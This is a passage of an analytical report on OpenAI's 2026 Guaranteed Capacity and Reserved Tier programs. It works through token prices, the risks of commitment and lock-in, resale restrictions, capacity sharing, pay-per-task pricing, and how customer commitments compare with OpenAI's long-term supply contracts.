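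OpenAI hasn't disclosed which price the discount applies to. Under its standard agreement, changes to its pricing page take effect 14 days after it posts them, so a customer whose order form doesn't fix a price may have to pay more on two weeks' notice.

### Token prices and spending in 2026

A fixed price looked attractive when the program launched because the price of OpenAI's flagship model had started rising again. According to Everpure's *Compute is the new bottleneck for frontier AI*, the price per million input tokens had fallen from $30 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $1.25 for GPT-5 in August 2025. It then rose to $5 with GPT-5.5. The day after the program launched, Tunguz (2026) argued in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* that OpenAI had apparently subsidised its flagship for a while and that real costs were now rising.

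Prices started falling again within weeks. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three new models, by about 80%, and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%. Both models were three weeks old, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Luna matched the benchmark score of GPT-5.4, the flagship in March, at about one-thirteenth of the older model's price per token, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*.

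Average prices fell too. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the effective price American businesses paid fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in early September. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's average fell 38%, to $0.48, in less than six weeks from 1 August. Silicon Data's index fell from about $2.07 in May to $0.97 at the end of August, according to Enterprise DNA's *LLM token prices have fallen almost 60% since May*. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) notes that no index covers all use.

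These price drops are much steeper than the 30% a year in the example. But the averages overstate how much any one model's price fell, because an average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, which a committed customer can do too.

For a customer that signed in May, how many tokens its commitment covered depended on which newer model it chose. *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's November prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, and $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With the mix of input and output tokens on Nixon and colleagues' platform, a customer moving from GPT-5.5 to Sol would need to use 2.6 times as many tokens to spend the same amount, while one moving to Astra would use about a third fewer.

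The number of tokens per task also changes, so a task can cost more even as tokens get cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices are 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. But when Willison had both models draw a pelican on a bicycle at their highest effort setting, the newer model cost 88.71 cents and the older one 63.21 cents, which implies that the newer one used about 75% more output tokens. One setting lower, the newer model cost 17.70 cents and the older one 33.85 cents. This is a single prompt, but token price was also a poor guide to cost on a full benchmark, where Claude Fable 5.1 cost $13,129 to run and GPT-6 Astra cost $5,324, although the two had the same token prices.

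PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) uses a typical agent task with 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens per attempt. At list price, one attempt costs 66 cents on GPT-5.5 and 24 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol. If Sol needed three times as many tokens, the attempt would cost 72 cents. PitchBook also counts failed attempts, so a model that succeeds half the time costs twice as much per completed task as per attempt. It notes that this still understates the cost of cheap models, because a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again.

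Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a conference in September that she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens, according to Roytburg. OpenAI would then bear the cost when a model used more tokens than expected. Customers with existing commitments would need to know how many completed tasks their remaining dollars would buy.

The total bill matters most for a commitment in dollars, and growth in use has mostly made up for lower prices so far. Paid token use rose 79% from October to November while the average price fell 39%, so spending grew 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that business spending on AI in Ramp's data reached a new peak in October, only 1.65% higher than in September.

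Individual companies can still miss their minimum. In August, average monthly AI spending fell from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee among the 1% of firms that spend the most. Ramp mentions summer holidays as one possible reason. A firm that had committed to its July level and saw the same drop would have used 90% of its commitment. Another fall of the same percentage would have taken it to 82%, below break-even.

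Such a firm would also save nothing by switching to cheaper OpenAI models. The crypto exchange Coinbase, in remarks that Tunguz quotes, said that sending prompts to cheaper models where appropriate had in some cases kept its costs roughly flat while its token use grew exponentially. A committed customer below its minimum pays the same whichever OpenAI model it uses, so it may as well use the most expensive one.

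### Dependence on one provider

A commitment makes switching to a rival much more expensive. Suppose that in the second year a rival's model can do half of the company's work for $4 million, compared with $5 million at OpenAI's list price. On pay-as-you-go, the company would save $1 million by switching. With the commitment, it would still owe OpenAI $8.5 million and would pay the $4 million on top. It should switch only if the rival's model is good enough to be worth an extra $4 million, so it will often keep using OpenAI's model even if the rival's is better.

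Companies do switch providers when they are free to. According to Tunguz, the software company Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic to a DeepSeek model and said the move saved it millions of dollars and improved performance on many core tasks. The ranking of the best models also changes quickly. When the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Willison lists Kimi's token prices at a fifth of Astra's. Kimi's small lead over Astra may not matter for a particular company's work, but the price difference is large enough to make Kimi worth testing.

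OpenAI says customers can move their spending from one of its models to another. If that includes models released during the term, customers won't be stuck on an old one. But switching doesn't help if all of OpenAI's models fall behind a rival's. OpenAI released new models every few weeks in the autumn of 2026, so it might catch up quickly, and a customer with a one-year contract probably wouldn't lose much by waiting. Over three years, a rival has much more time to build a lasting lead, or cheap models could become good enough for most of the customer's work.

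In *OpenAI Guaranteed Capacity Makes AI Compute an Enterprise Planning Issue* (2026), Shapiro warns that models and agents can become so deeply embedded in how a company works that it is hard to leave, and this can happen without any contract. The commitment adds a financial penalty to the technical work of moving. A company can limit the penalty by committing only the money it would spend at OpenAI anyway. If it commits half of its $10 million budget and still gets 15% off, it saves $750,000 a year and can spend the other half anywhere.

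However, a rival's low price may not last. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon at $2 per million input tokens and scheduled both prices to double on 1 December. A company that refuses all commitments so it can keep switching to the cheapest model will sometimes switch just before the price rises.

### Cancelling a commitment or selling what is left

Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer that has committed to too much can't cancel its minimum commitment unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise. If the agreement ends early, any unpaid minimum is due immediately, unless the customer ended it for cause. A company that had promised $8.5 million a year for three years and stopped paying after the first could owe $17 million at once. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), a page that tracks the agreement, shows that minimum commitments were still non-cancellable in the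 version dated January 2026.

US government buyers have more protection. Their version of the terms leaves out the immediate payment, and OpenAI promises to refund unused fees pro rata if it discontinues a service they contracted for. Guaranteed Capacity contracts may have their own terms on both points.

Reselling unused tokens would reduce the risk. If the company that uses only $7 million of its $10 million could sell the other $3 million worth at 25% below list price, it would get back $2.25 million, turning a loss of $1.5 million into a saving of $750,000. But the standard agreement forbids customers to resell or lease access to their account, or to sell or transfer API keys. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) also prohibits selling or transferring prepaid credits, which expire after a year unless OpenAI specifies otherwise. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November,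 contains no exception for Guaranteed Capacity.

OpenAI has an obvious reason to ban customers from reselling tokens, since a trader could otherwise commit to a huge volume, get the largest discount and undercut OpenAI's list price.

Customers may, however, use the models in applications they offer to others. The software company ServiceNow signed a three-year deal in January 2026 to build OpenAI's models into its platforms, and the contract reportedly includes a revenue commitment, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026). A software company with spare tokens can lower the price of its AI features or give users more of them. A corporate group can share one account among its affiliates, so one subsidiary can use what another doesn't need. A company that uses AI only for its own staff has fewer ways to use up a surplus,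 so it should commit to less.

### Customers without a commitment

A guarantee for some customers can mean more refusals for others, depending on whether OpenAI reserves the capacity as "dedicated" or "shared". Successive versions of its product page used these two different words. Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of capacity and has guaranteed 60. At a given moment, the guaranteed customers use only 45, and everyone else wants 50.

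If the 60 units are dedicated, the other customers can use only the remaining 40. OpenAI refuses 10 units of their demand while 15 reserved units sit idle. In a shared pool, the others can borrow the idle units. Total demand is 95, so OpenAI serves everyone and has 5 units to spare.

If the guaranteed customers then use all 60 units, sharing no longer helps.

| Situation | Guaranteed customers served | Other customers served | Other customers refused | Idle capacity |
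|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated, guaranteed customers want 45 | 45 | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| Shared, guaranteed customers want 45 | 45 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Either kind, guaranteed customers want 60 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, total demand is 110 units, and OpenAI would have to refuse 10 units even if it had sold no guarantees. If it cut everyone's requests in proportion, the 60-unit group would lose about 5.5 units and the others about 4.5. With the guarantee, the customers without one lose all 10 units, which is 20% of their demand instead of 9%.

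This is probably most common during working hours. Stevens found that business use follows the working week, so customers with and without guarantees tend to be busy at the same time. A shared pool has plenty of spare capacity on a Sunday but much less on a weekday afternoon. A customer without a commitment would therefore learn little about the risk it was taking by tracking how often the API refused its requests over a quiet weekend.

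Sharing is also better for OpenAI, because it can earn money from units that would otherwise be idle. If a guaranteed customer falls short of its annual minimum, OpenAI is in effect paid twice for some of its capacity.

Customers without commitments would benefit if the program helped OpenAI expand. With 10 more units, OpenAI could serve all 110 units of demand in the last row. But a guarantee can take effect as soon as a customer signs, while a new data centre can take years to build, so those customers may face more refusals until the new capacity is ready.

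## Reserved Tier and sales through cloud providers, June to December 2026

About two months after launching Guaranteed Capacity, OpenAI began selling Reserved Tier, a more precise kind of reservation. An Enterprise customer reserves capacity on one model, measured in dollars of use per minute. Reserved Tier covers GPT-5.6 and later models. Scale Tier, which sells tokens per minute, remains for older ones.

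Reserved Tier probably began in July 2026. OpenAI's changelog has no entry for it between June and 5 November, so the date is inferred from other pages. An early version of the Reserved Tier page uses GPT-5.6, released on 9 July, as its example and refers to Priority processing, a name OpenAI dropped on 30 July. This suggests the page was written between those dates, though OpenAI could have left the old name in place for a while. A July copy of OpenAI's Scale Tier page doesn't mention Reserved Tier, which also suggests the product was new that month.

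### Priority processing becomes Fast mode

OpenAI renamed Priority processing to Fast mode and made it faster. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, it runs up to 2.5 times as fast as standard processing, at twice the price. Customers didn't have to change their software, because OpenAI sends requests marked "priority" to Fast mode.

OpenAI dropped its speed promise for the whole GPT-6 generation, not only for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists seven GPT-6 models, all with 99.9% uptime but none with a promised speed. The models may well be fast in practice, but customers can't claim a credit when they are slow.

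In August, OpenAI announced Ultrafast, an option faster than Fast mode that it said was up to 14 times as fast as standard processing on GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, it opened Ultrafast on GPT-6.1 Sol to all API customers, subject to rate limits. Reserved Tier covers standard processing and Fast mode, and OpenAI doesn't mention Ultrafast in the tier's rules, so customers who need it will probably have to pay for it separately.

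### What two dollars a minute buys

Suppose a customer reserves $2 per minute on GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released on 17 November. Each minute, OpenAI adds up the list price of the customer's standard and Fast mode requests to that model. The reservation covers the first $2, and OpenAI charges anything above that at the pay-as-you-go rate.

GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens at standard speed. In a quiet minute, the customer sends 600,000 input tokens and receives 40,000 output tokens. The input costs $1.20 and the output 40 cents, for a total of $1.60, which the reservation covers. The customer can't save the unused 40 cents of the reservation for later.

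In a busy minute, the customer sends 900,000 input tokens, which cost $1.80, and receives 80,000 output tokens, which cost $0.80. The total is $2.60, so the customer pays $0.60 on top of its reservation.

If a reserved dollar costs one dollar, the customer pays $4.60 for the two minutes, compared with $4.20 without a reservation. The difference is the 40 cents of reserved capacity it didn't use in the quiet minute. At that price, over any period, a reservation costs more than pay-as-you-go by the amount the customer leaves unused.

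Reserved usage may cost more than the same usage at standard prices, though. Scale Tier charged $750 a day for 50,000 tokens per minute on GPT-5.5, which comes to $10.42 per million tokens at full use, more than twice the standard input price. Before signing, a buyer should check the price, minimum term and promised uptime with the sales team or on OpenAI's Reserved Tier page, which has separate headings for prices, service levels and policies. Scale Tier has a 30-day minimum and promises 99.9% uptime, but those terms may not apply to Reserved Tier.

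How much work $2 buys depends heavily on the model and speed. The table uses OpenAI's autumn prices for prompts of ordinary length. The last column assumes the average request on Nixon and colleagues' platform (5,850 input and 410 output tokens), with no cached input.

| Model and speed | Price per million tokens, input / output | Input tokens for $2 | Output tokens for $2 | Average requests for $2 |
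|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, standard | $0.10 / $0.50 | 20 million | 4 million | 2,531 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, standard | $2 / $10 | 1 million | 200,000 | 126 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Fast mode | $4 / $20 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 63 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, standard | $8 / $40 | 250,000 | 50,000 | 31 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Fast mode | $16 / $80 | 125,000 | 25,000 | 15 |

The input and output columns are alternatives, so $2 buys a million input tokens on GPT-6.2 Sol, 200,000 output tokens, or some mixture. Reserved Tier customers don't need to predict their ratio of input to output, whereas Scale Tier customers on GPT-5 had to buy the two separately.

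Scale Tier reservations included faster, steadier output, but Reserved Tier customers use up their reservation sooner when they choose a faster speed. If the customer sent its quiet minute's traffic in Fast mode, the cost would double to $3.20, and it would owe $1.20 beyond the reservation. An accidental switch to Fast mode could use up capacity that the company wanted for something else. Since 21 October, administrators have been able to choose which speeds each project may use, so a company can stop a test project from running in Fast mode.

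Unlike on Scale Tier, requests beyond the reservation can stay in Fast mode at Fast mode prices, but they still run without reserved capacity.

### Long prompts, regions and cached input

Long prompts use up a reservation faster than their length suggests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a prompt with more than 272,000 input tokens doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole request. OpenAI's Fast mode prices for GPT-6.2 Sol follow the same pattern. If the model's standard prices do too, a request with 300,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs $1.23, compared with 62 cents at the ordinary rates. Two such requests in the same minute would exceed a $2 reservation.

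A customer can use one reservation in several regions, but for eligible models released since 5 March 2026, OpenAI charges 10% extra to keep processing in a particular region. With that surcharge, a $2 reservation covers about 909,000 input tokens on GPT-6.2 Sol instead of a million. In June, the guide for Codex users still listed it as unknown whether Guaranteed Capacity was tied to a region.

Caching greatly reduces the cost of a request. Cached input on GPT-6.2 Sol costs 10 cents per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price. If 80% of the input in an average request comes from the cache, the request costs about 0.7 cents instead of 1.6 cents, and $2 covers 289 requests instead of 126. These figures exclude the charge for storing input in the cache. A company that runs agents should measure how much of its input is cached before it decides how much to reserve.

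OpenAI doesn't cover Batch and Flex requests with Reserved Tier, which makes sense for work that can wait.

### Price changes during a reservation

The unit is a dollar of list-price use, so a price cut increases the amount of work a customer has reserved. After OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July, $2 per minute covered 10 million input tokens instead of 2 million.

For a growing company, this is much better than Scale Tier, where a unit always provides the same number of tokens. But if the company still needs only 2 million input tokens a minute, it now pays $2 for 40 cents' worth of use until it can reduce the reservation, so the length of the minimum term matters a lot.

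OpenAI also takes on a risk, because if it honours existing reservations at the new price, it has to keep up to five times as many tokens per minute available to those customers. It can do that easily if the price fell because the model became cheaper to run, but it would need more chips if it cut the price to win business from rivals.

Prices can also rise. On 21 August, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 to $4 per million input tokens and from $30 to $20 per million output tokens, but called this a promotion that would last at least until 21 November. A customer who reserved just enough for its needs at the promotional price would have had too little if the old price returned. The shortfall would have been larger for output, where $2 would have bought about 67,000 tokens instead of 100,000.

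Each reservation covers one model, which may be the biggest drawback. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks after that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the newest versions gave better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A customer with a long reservation on GPT-6.1 Sol might have wanted to switch immediately, and its contract would have determined whether it could transfer the reservation to the new model.

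### How Reserved Tier differs from Guaranteed Capacity

The two products are best treated as separate offers, since neither one's page mentions the other. The application form's old web address does lead to the Reserved Tier page, but so does the one for Reserved Capacity, so OpenAI may have sent everyone interested in reservations to whatever it was then selling.

| | Guaranteed Capacity | Reserved Tier |
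|---|---|---|
| Unit | Dollars of annual spending | Dollars of use per minute |
| Promise | Access to compute based on spending | The reserved rate, on top of rate limits, even at peak demand |
| Coverage | OpenAI's products and supported model families | One model |
| Unused amount | No published rule | Expires every minute |
| Use above the amount | No published rule | Pay-as-you-go rates |

Reserved Tier's guarantee is easier to check than Guaranteed Capacity's. If a customer with a $2 reservation has used only $1.60 in a minute and OpenAI refuses its next small request for lack of capacity, OpenAI has failed to deliver. A Guaranteed Capacity customer would need a rate in its private contract to make the same complaint. But it can shift its spending when a better model comes out.

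Dollars per minute would also be a convenient unit for the rate in a Guaranteed Capacity contract. A commitment of $12 million a year, spread evenly, comes to $22.83 a minute. On GPT-6.2 Sol, with average requests and no cached input, that would pay for about 9 million tokens per minute. The contract could then let the customer use up to, say, three times that rate at peak times. OpenAI may already write contracts this way, but there is no public evidence that it does.

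A large customer might sign an annual commitment for the discount and reserve capacity only for its most urgent work, much as AWS customers can combine a Savings Plan with a reservation. OpenAI says that all processing modes count towards an annual Enterprise commitment, so Reserved Tier spending may count too, but the customer should get that in writing and ask how its discount applies. OpenAI deducts use from a reservation at list price, so a discount doesn't make the reservation cover more tokens. Any saving would have to come from a lower price for the reservation itself.

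### Buying OpenAI models through a cloud provider

On 1 June, thirteen days after the Guaranteed Capacity launch, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 available on Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft's Azure already sold OpenAI's models, and Google Cloud began selling them in October.

Buying through a cloud provider can cost the same as buying directly from OpenAI. On 18 November, the day after GPT-6.2 Sol came out, ModelIndex's *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed the model at $2 for input and $10 for output from OpenAI, Bedrock and Azure. Bedrock and Azure both charged 10% more for processing in a US region.

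The main attraction of buying through a cloud provider is that many large companies have already committed to spend a minimum amount with one. Suppose a company has committed to spend $20 million with AWS this year but expects to use only $17 million. It also wants $3 million of OpenAI model usage at list price. If its AWS contract counts spending on Bedrock, it can buy that usage there and pay only the $20 million it already owes. If it buys directly from OpenAI at an assumed 15% discount, it pays OpenAI $2.55 million and still owes AWS the full $20 million.

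Buying directly from OpenAI is cheaper if the company would have spent all $20 million on other AWS services. Buying the models through Bedrock would then bring its total to $23 million, and the direct discount would save it $450,000. So a company should estimate how much of its cloud commitment it is likely to leave unused before it signs another commitment with OpenAI.

OpenAI didn't name the cloud providers it supported, so it is unclear whether purchases through Amazon or Google count towards Guaranteed Capacity. Amazon is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI had signed a partnership with it in February and was about to start selling through it. Google is less likely, because Google Cloud didn't yet sell OpenAI's models in May.

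Even if a purchase counts, OpenAI would have to decide how much of it to count. When a customer pays AWS $3 million for OpenAI models, AWS presumably keeps some of the money. The customer would like the full $3 million to count towards both its AWS commitment and its OpenAI one, but OpenAI has a reason to count only what it receives.

OpenAI can extend the spending commitment to other clouds more easily than the guarantee of access. Bedrock customers send their requests to AWS, so OpenAI can't guarantee that those requests will go through unless AWS has also set aside capacity. A customer that wants a reservation through its cloud provider may be better off buying the provider's own, such as Azure's provisioned throughput.

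### Paying only for completed tasks

OpenAI has also tried a very different kind of contract, in which customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support request. In August, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that the company had recently offered this option to some major customers. Salesforce and other AI providers were beginning to try similar pricing.

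The agent task in PitchBook's example costs 24 cents per attempt on GPT-6.2 Sol. Suppose OpenAI charges 60 cents for each completed task. If the model succeeds half the time, each success takes 48 cents' worth of tokens, and OpenAI earns 12 cents more than it would have by selling the tokens. If the model succeeds only 30% of the time, each success takes 80 cents' worth, and OpenAI earns 20 cents less.

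A customer that pays by the token bears that loss itself. If the customer instead pays by completed task, with no minimum, OpenAI bears the cost of failed attempts and the risk that the customer has less work than expected. Such a contract is attractive to a company that isn't sure how well AI will do a job, but it makes OpenAI's revenue much less certain.

The hard part is agreeing on what counts as completed. Someone who stops replying to a support chatbot may have got an answer or given up. The fee depends on which the software records, so the customer would need to check the record, for instance by counting how many people contact the company again within a week. Resolved support requests are at least easy to count. It would be much harder to agree on when a piece of research or a large software change was finished.

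OpenAI's leaders have encouraged customers to judge prices by the completed task rather than the token. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense", according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs. He was speaking at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so he had a commercial reason to argue this, although Willison's pelican test supports his point.

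Charging per completed task doesn't guarantee capacity. OpenAI earns nothing from a request it refuses, so it has some incentive to keep the service running, but the customer can lose far more than OpenAI's fee when the service fails. OpenAI could combine the two contracts by charging per completed task and deducting the fees from an annual commitment. The customer would then avoid paying for failures but would still owe the full commitment if it had too little work.

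### Evidence that customers signed up

As of early December 2026, no Guaranteed Capacity customer appears to have been publicly named. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have announced that the first allocation sold out or that it held the second sale Altman said it planned.

This is only weak evidence that few companies signed. Large customers often keep supply contracts private and might not want rivals to know how much AI they expect to use. ServiceNow's three-year deal shows that at least one software company wanted a long agreement with OpenAI, but ServiceNow signed in January, four months before the program existed.

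It is just as unclear why the application form disappeared, although if the allocation had sold out, OpenAI would have had a reason to say so publicly.

Evidence on the shortage is mixed. Osmonbekov reported that OpenAI paused $200 ChatGPT sign-ups in September, which suggests that it had little capacity to spare for a second sale. By 28 October, however, OpenAI was offering eligible ChatGPT Pro and Business subscribers up to $500 a month in free API credits, enough for more than 31,000 average requests on GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI would be unlikely to give away that much use if it were desperately short of chips, although it may have expected most subscribers to claim little of it. If capacity was becoming easier to get, customers had less reason to pay for a guarantee or to sign for three years.

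OpenAI confidentially filed for a share sale on 10 June, according to *OpenAI's Guaranteed Capacity*, the guide for Codex users. A public filing could provide better evidence, since it would probably disclose how much future revenue OpenAI had under contract. However, OpenAI might not report Guaranteed Capacity separately.

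## Whether customer commitments can support OpenAI's own contracts

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much its customers have committed to spend under Guaranteed Capacity. More is known about what it owes its own suppliers, and that amount grew considerably after the launch.

### What OpenAI plans to spend and what it has signed

In a July 2026 presentation for a computing deal, later seen by the Financial Times, OpenAI projected that it would spend about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure from 2026 through 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). That is 43% more than the $600 billion target it gave investors in February, though the earlier figure may have included less infrastructure.

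Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* reports that OpenAI also forecast revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, a five-year total of $840 billion. OpenAI therefore planned to spend $16 billion more on computing than it expected to earn from all its customers. It expected to burn $278 billion in cash over the same period. Revenue and cash burn together come to $1,118 billion. If OpenAI paid the whole computing bill itself, $262 billion of that would be left for salaries and all other costs. Stan notes that partners finance much of the construction, so OpenAI may not pay for some of it until after 2030.

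OpenAI could still change these plans, but signed contracts are harder to escape. In November, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion of these contracts, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. This total includes some contracts at their maximum value and leaves out data-centre leases. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) cites a similar Wall Street Journal figure of about $750 billion to the end of the decade.

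It is still unclear how much of this OpenAI could avoid paying. AIStockWire found no public cancellation terms for $688 billion of the total. OpenAI can cancel part of the other $42.4 billion, which it owes to CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras. Anthropic had to publish its terms when it sold shares to the public in November, and it cannot cancel $441.7 billion of its contracts unless the supplier fails to deliver or commits another serious breach. OpenAI's contracts may be just as strict.

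### The revenue that has to pay for it

In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the reported figure was $50 billion. The difference came from accounting, not from a loss of customers. Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that the higher figure was an attempt to count revenue the way Anthropic does. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

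Growth then stalled, and annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The newspaper's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

The year as a whole looks better. OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second (KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*) and $10 billion in the third. A fourth quarter at the November rate would add $12.5 billion, bringing the total to $34.9 billion, well above the $30 billion goal reported in April. But OpenAI also expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise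 run rate doubled’*).

OpenAI forecasts revenue of about $105 billion and a cash burn of $40 billion for 2027. It has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for just over three years at that rate. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and spending matched the forecast, it would burn $95 billion that year, and the money would last about 16 months. OpenAI would presumably cut its spending before then, but only as far as its supply contracts allowed.

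### How much commitments could cover

Suppose half of OpenAI's $50 billion in annual revenue comes from businesses, the share it had hoped to reach by the end of 2026, and a quarter of that business revenue is under three-year commitments. Those customers would owe OpenAI $6.25 billion a year, or $18.75 billion in total, which is 2.6% of the $730.4 billion in signed computing contracts.

A quarter is probably too high for a program with no publicly named customers, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Even if every OpenAI customer, including every ChatGPT subscriber, had signed for three years at the current rate of spending, they would owe $150 billion, about a fifth of the total.

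Comparing totals slightly understates the program's contribution, because some of the supply contracts run much longer than three years. On a yearly basis, $6.25 billion is 3.7% of the average of $171 billion a year that OpenAI plans to spend on computing to 2030. The share would be higher in 2027, when spending should still be below that average, and lower towards the end of the decade.

### Supply contracts signed since May

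The largest new contract is a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio, which OpenAI agreed to in August with SB Energy, a SoftBank company. The site will have at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The first 800 megawatts of computing capacity should open in 2028, and construction should continue through 2032.

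*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites figures from SB Energy's filing to sell shares. The company has a backlog of about $439 billion but expects to record only about $1 billion of it as revenue within 24 months. SB Energy calls the backlog a hypothetical estimate, and the figure may include other customers. But OpenAI is clearly a very large part of SB Energy's business, and nearly all the payments fall after 2028.

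In November, OpenAI signed a six-year contract for 457 megawatts of capacity with TensorWave, a cloud company that uses AMD's chips. Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026) reports that the first part should come online in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. No other customer will share the capacity. Neither company disclosed the price.

A customer that signed a three-year Guaranteed Capacity contract at the launch can leave in May 2029. At that point, OpenAI will still have almost five years of payments left to TensorWave if their six-year contract starts when the last site is completed. The Ohio campus will be only partly built, and its lease will last until 2048 if it starts when the campus opens in 2028.

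### When a customer leaves after three years

Suppose OpenAI rents some capacity for five years at $100 million a year, sells all of it to one customer for three years at $130 million a year, and has no other costs. After three years OpenAI has received $390 million and paid $300 million, so it has made $90 million. If the customer doesn't renew, OpenAI still owes $200 million for the remaining two years and has no buyer for the capacity.

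OpenAI now needs to earn $110 million from the capacity over the last two years, or $55 million a year, to break even. Whether it can depends on what the chips are worth by then. In the middle rows of the table, OpenAI resells the capacity each year at the market price, which is $130 million in the first year and falls steadily after that.

| After the third year | Five-year revenue | Five-year supply cost | Result |
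|---|---|---|---|
| Customer renews at the same price | $650 million | $500 million | $150 million profit |
| OpenAI resells; price has fallen 20% a year | $510 million | $500 million | $10 million profit |
| OpenAI resells; price has fallen 30% a year | $466 million | $500 million | $34 million loss |
| Capacity stays empty | $390 million | $500 million | $110 million loss |

OpenAI would lose little if customers left during a shortage like that of spring 2026, because it could sell the capacity to someone else or use it for its own research. But customers are most likely to leave when they can get capacity more cheaply elsewhere, which is also when OpenAI would get the least for it. Many three-year contracts signed around the same time would also end around the same time, so OpenAI could lose many customers at once.

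OpenAI could avoid the risk by charging the customer enough over three years to cover all five years of rent. It would have to charge $167 million a year, 28% more than in the example, but Guaranteed Capacity gives customers a discount for committing.

### The price of a shorter supply contract

Another solution would be to rent the capacity for only three years, but the suppliers' own figures show that this is expensive. In a later post, also titled *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) collected prices from company filings and investor presentations and converted them to dollars per megawatt per year.

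| Length of commitment | Supplier and buyer | Price per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | CoreWeave, short contracts | About $40 million |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google | $22 million to $50 million (HSBC estimate) |
| Three years | IREN, recent contracts | More than $20 million |
| Five years | IREN with Nvidia | $18.2 million to $18.7 million |
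| Five years or more | Nscale, average | $13.45 million |
| Five years | IREN with Microsoft | $9.7 million |

IREN, which builds data centres and rents out the chips in them, is spending an estimated $43 million to $45 million per megawatt on a site for Microsoft. Microsoft will pay about $48 million per megawatt over five years, which covers the construction but leaves little for power, staff and interest. A supplier that takes a three-month contract has no assurance of recovering its construction costs, so it wants to be paid for the risk.

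The size of the price gap is much less certain. The companies signed these contracts at different times, for different chips, and CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July alone. They also measure power differently. If CoreWeave's figure covers only the computing equipment, its $40 million would be about $25 million per megawatt for the whole facility. The price difference between three-year and five-year contracts is small judging by Nvidia's contract but large judging by Microsoft's. CoreWeave also renewed a contract for some older chips for three years on terms typical of a one-year contract.

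Still, the higher price of shorter contracts may explain why OpenAI signs long supply contracts even though its customers commit for at most three years. The middle of the five-year range is about $14 million, and IREN's three-year price is at least 40% higher. With a 40% premium, the capacity in the example would cost OpenAI $141 million a year on a three-year contract. OpenAI would not be committed to paying for the fourth and fifth years, but it would lose $11 million in each of the first three.

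At the five-year prices, TensorWave's 457-megawatt contract would cost roughly $4.4 billion to $8.5 billion a year, or $27 billion to $51 billion over six years. The true figure could be lower, because AMD's chips may well be cheaper than Nvidia's. On this estimate, the hypothetical $6.25 billion a year in customer commitments would pay for roughly this one contract, and only for three of its six years.

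### Commitments, prepayments and annualised revenue

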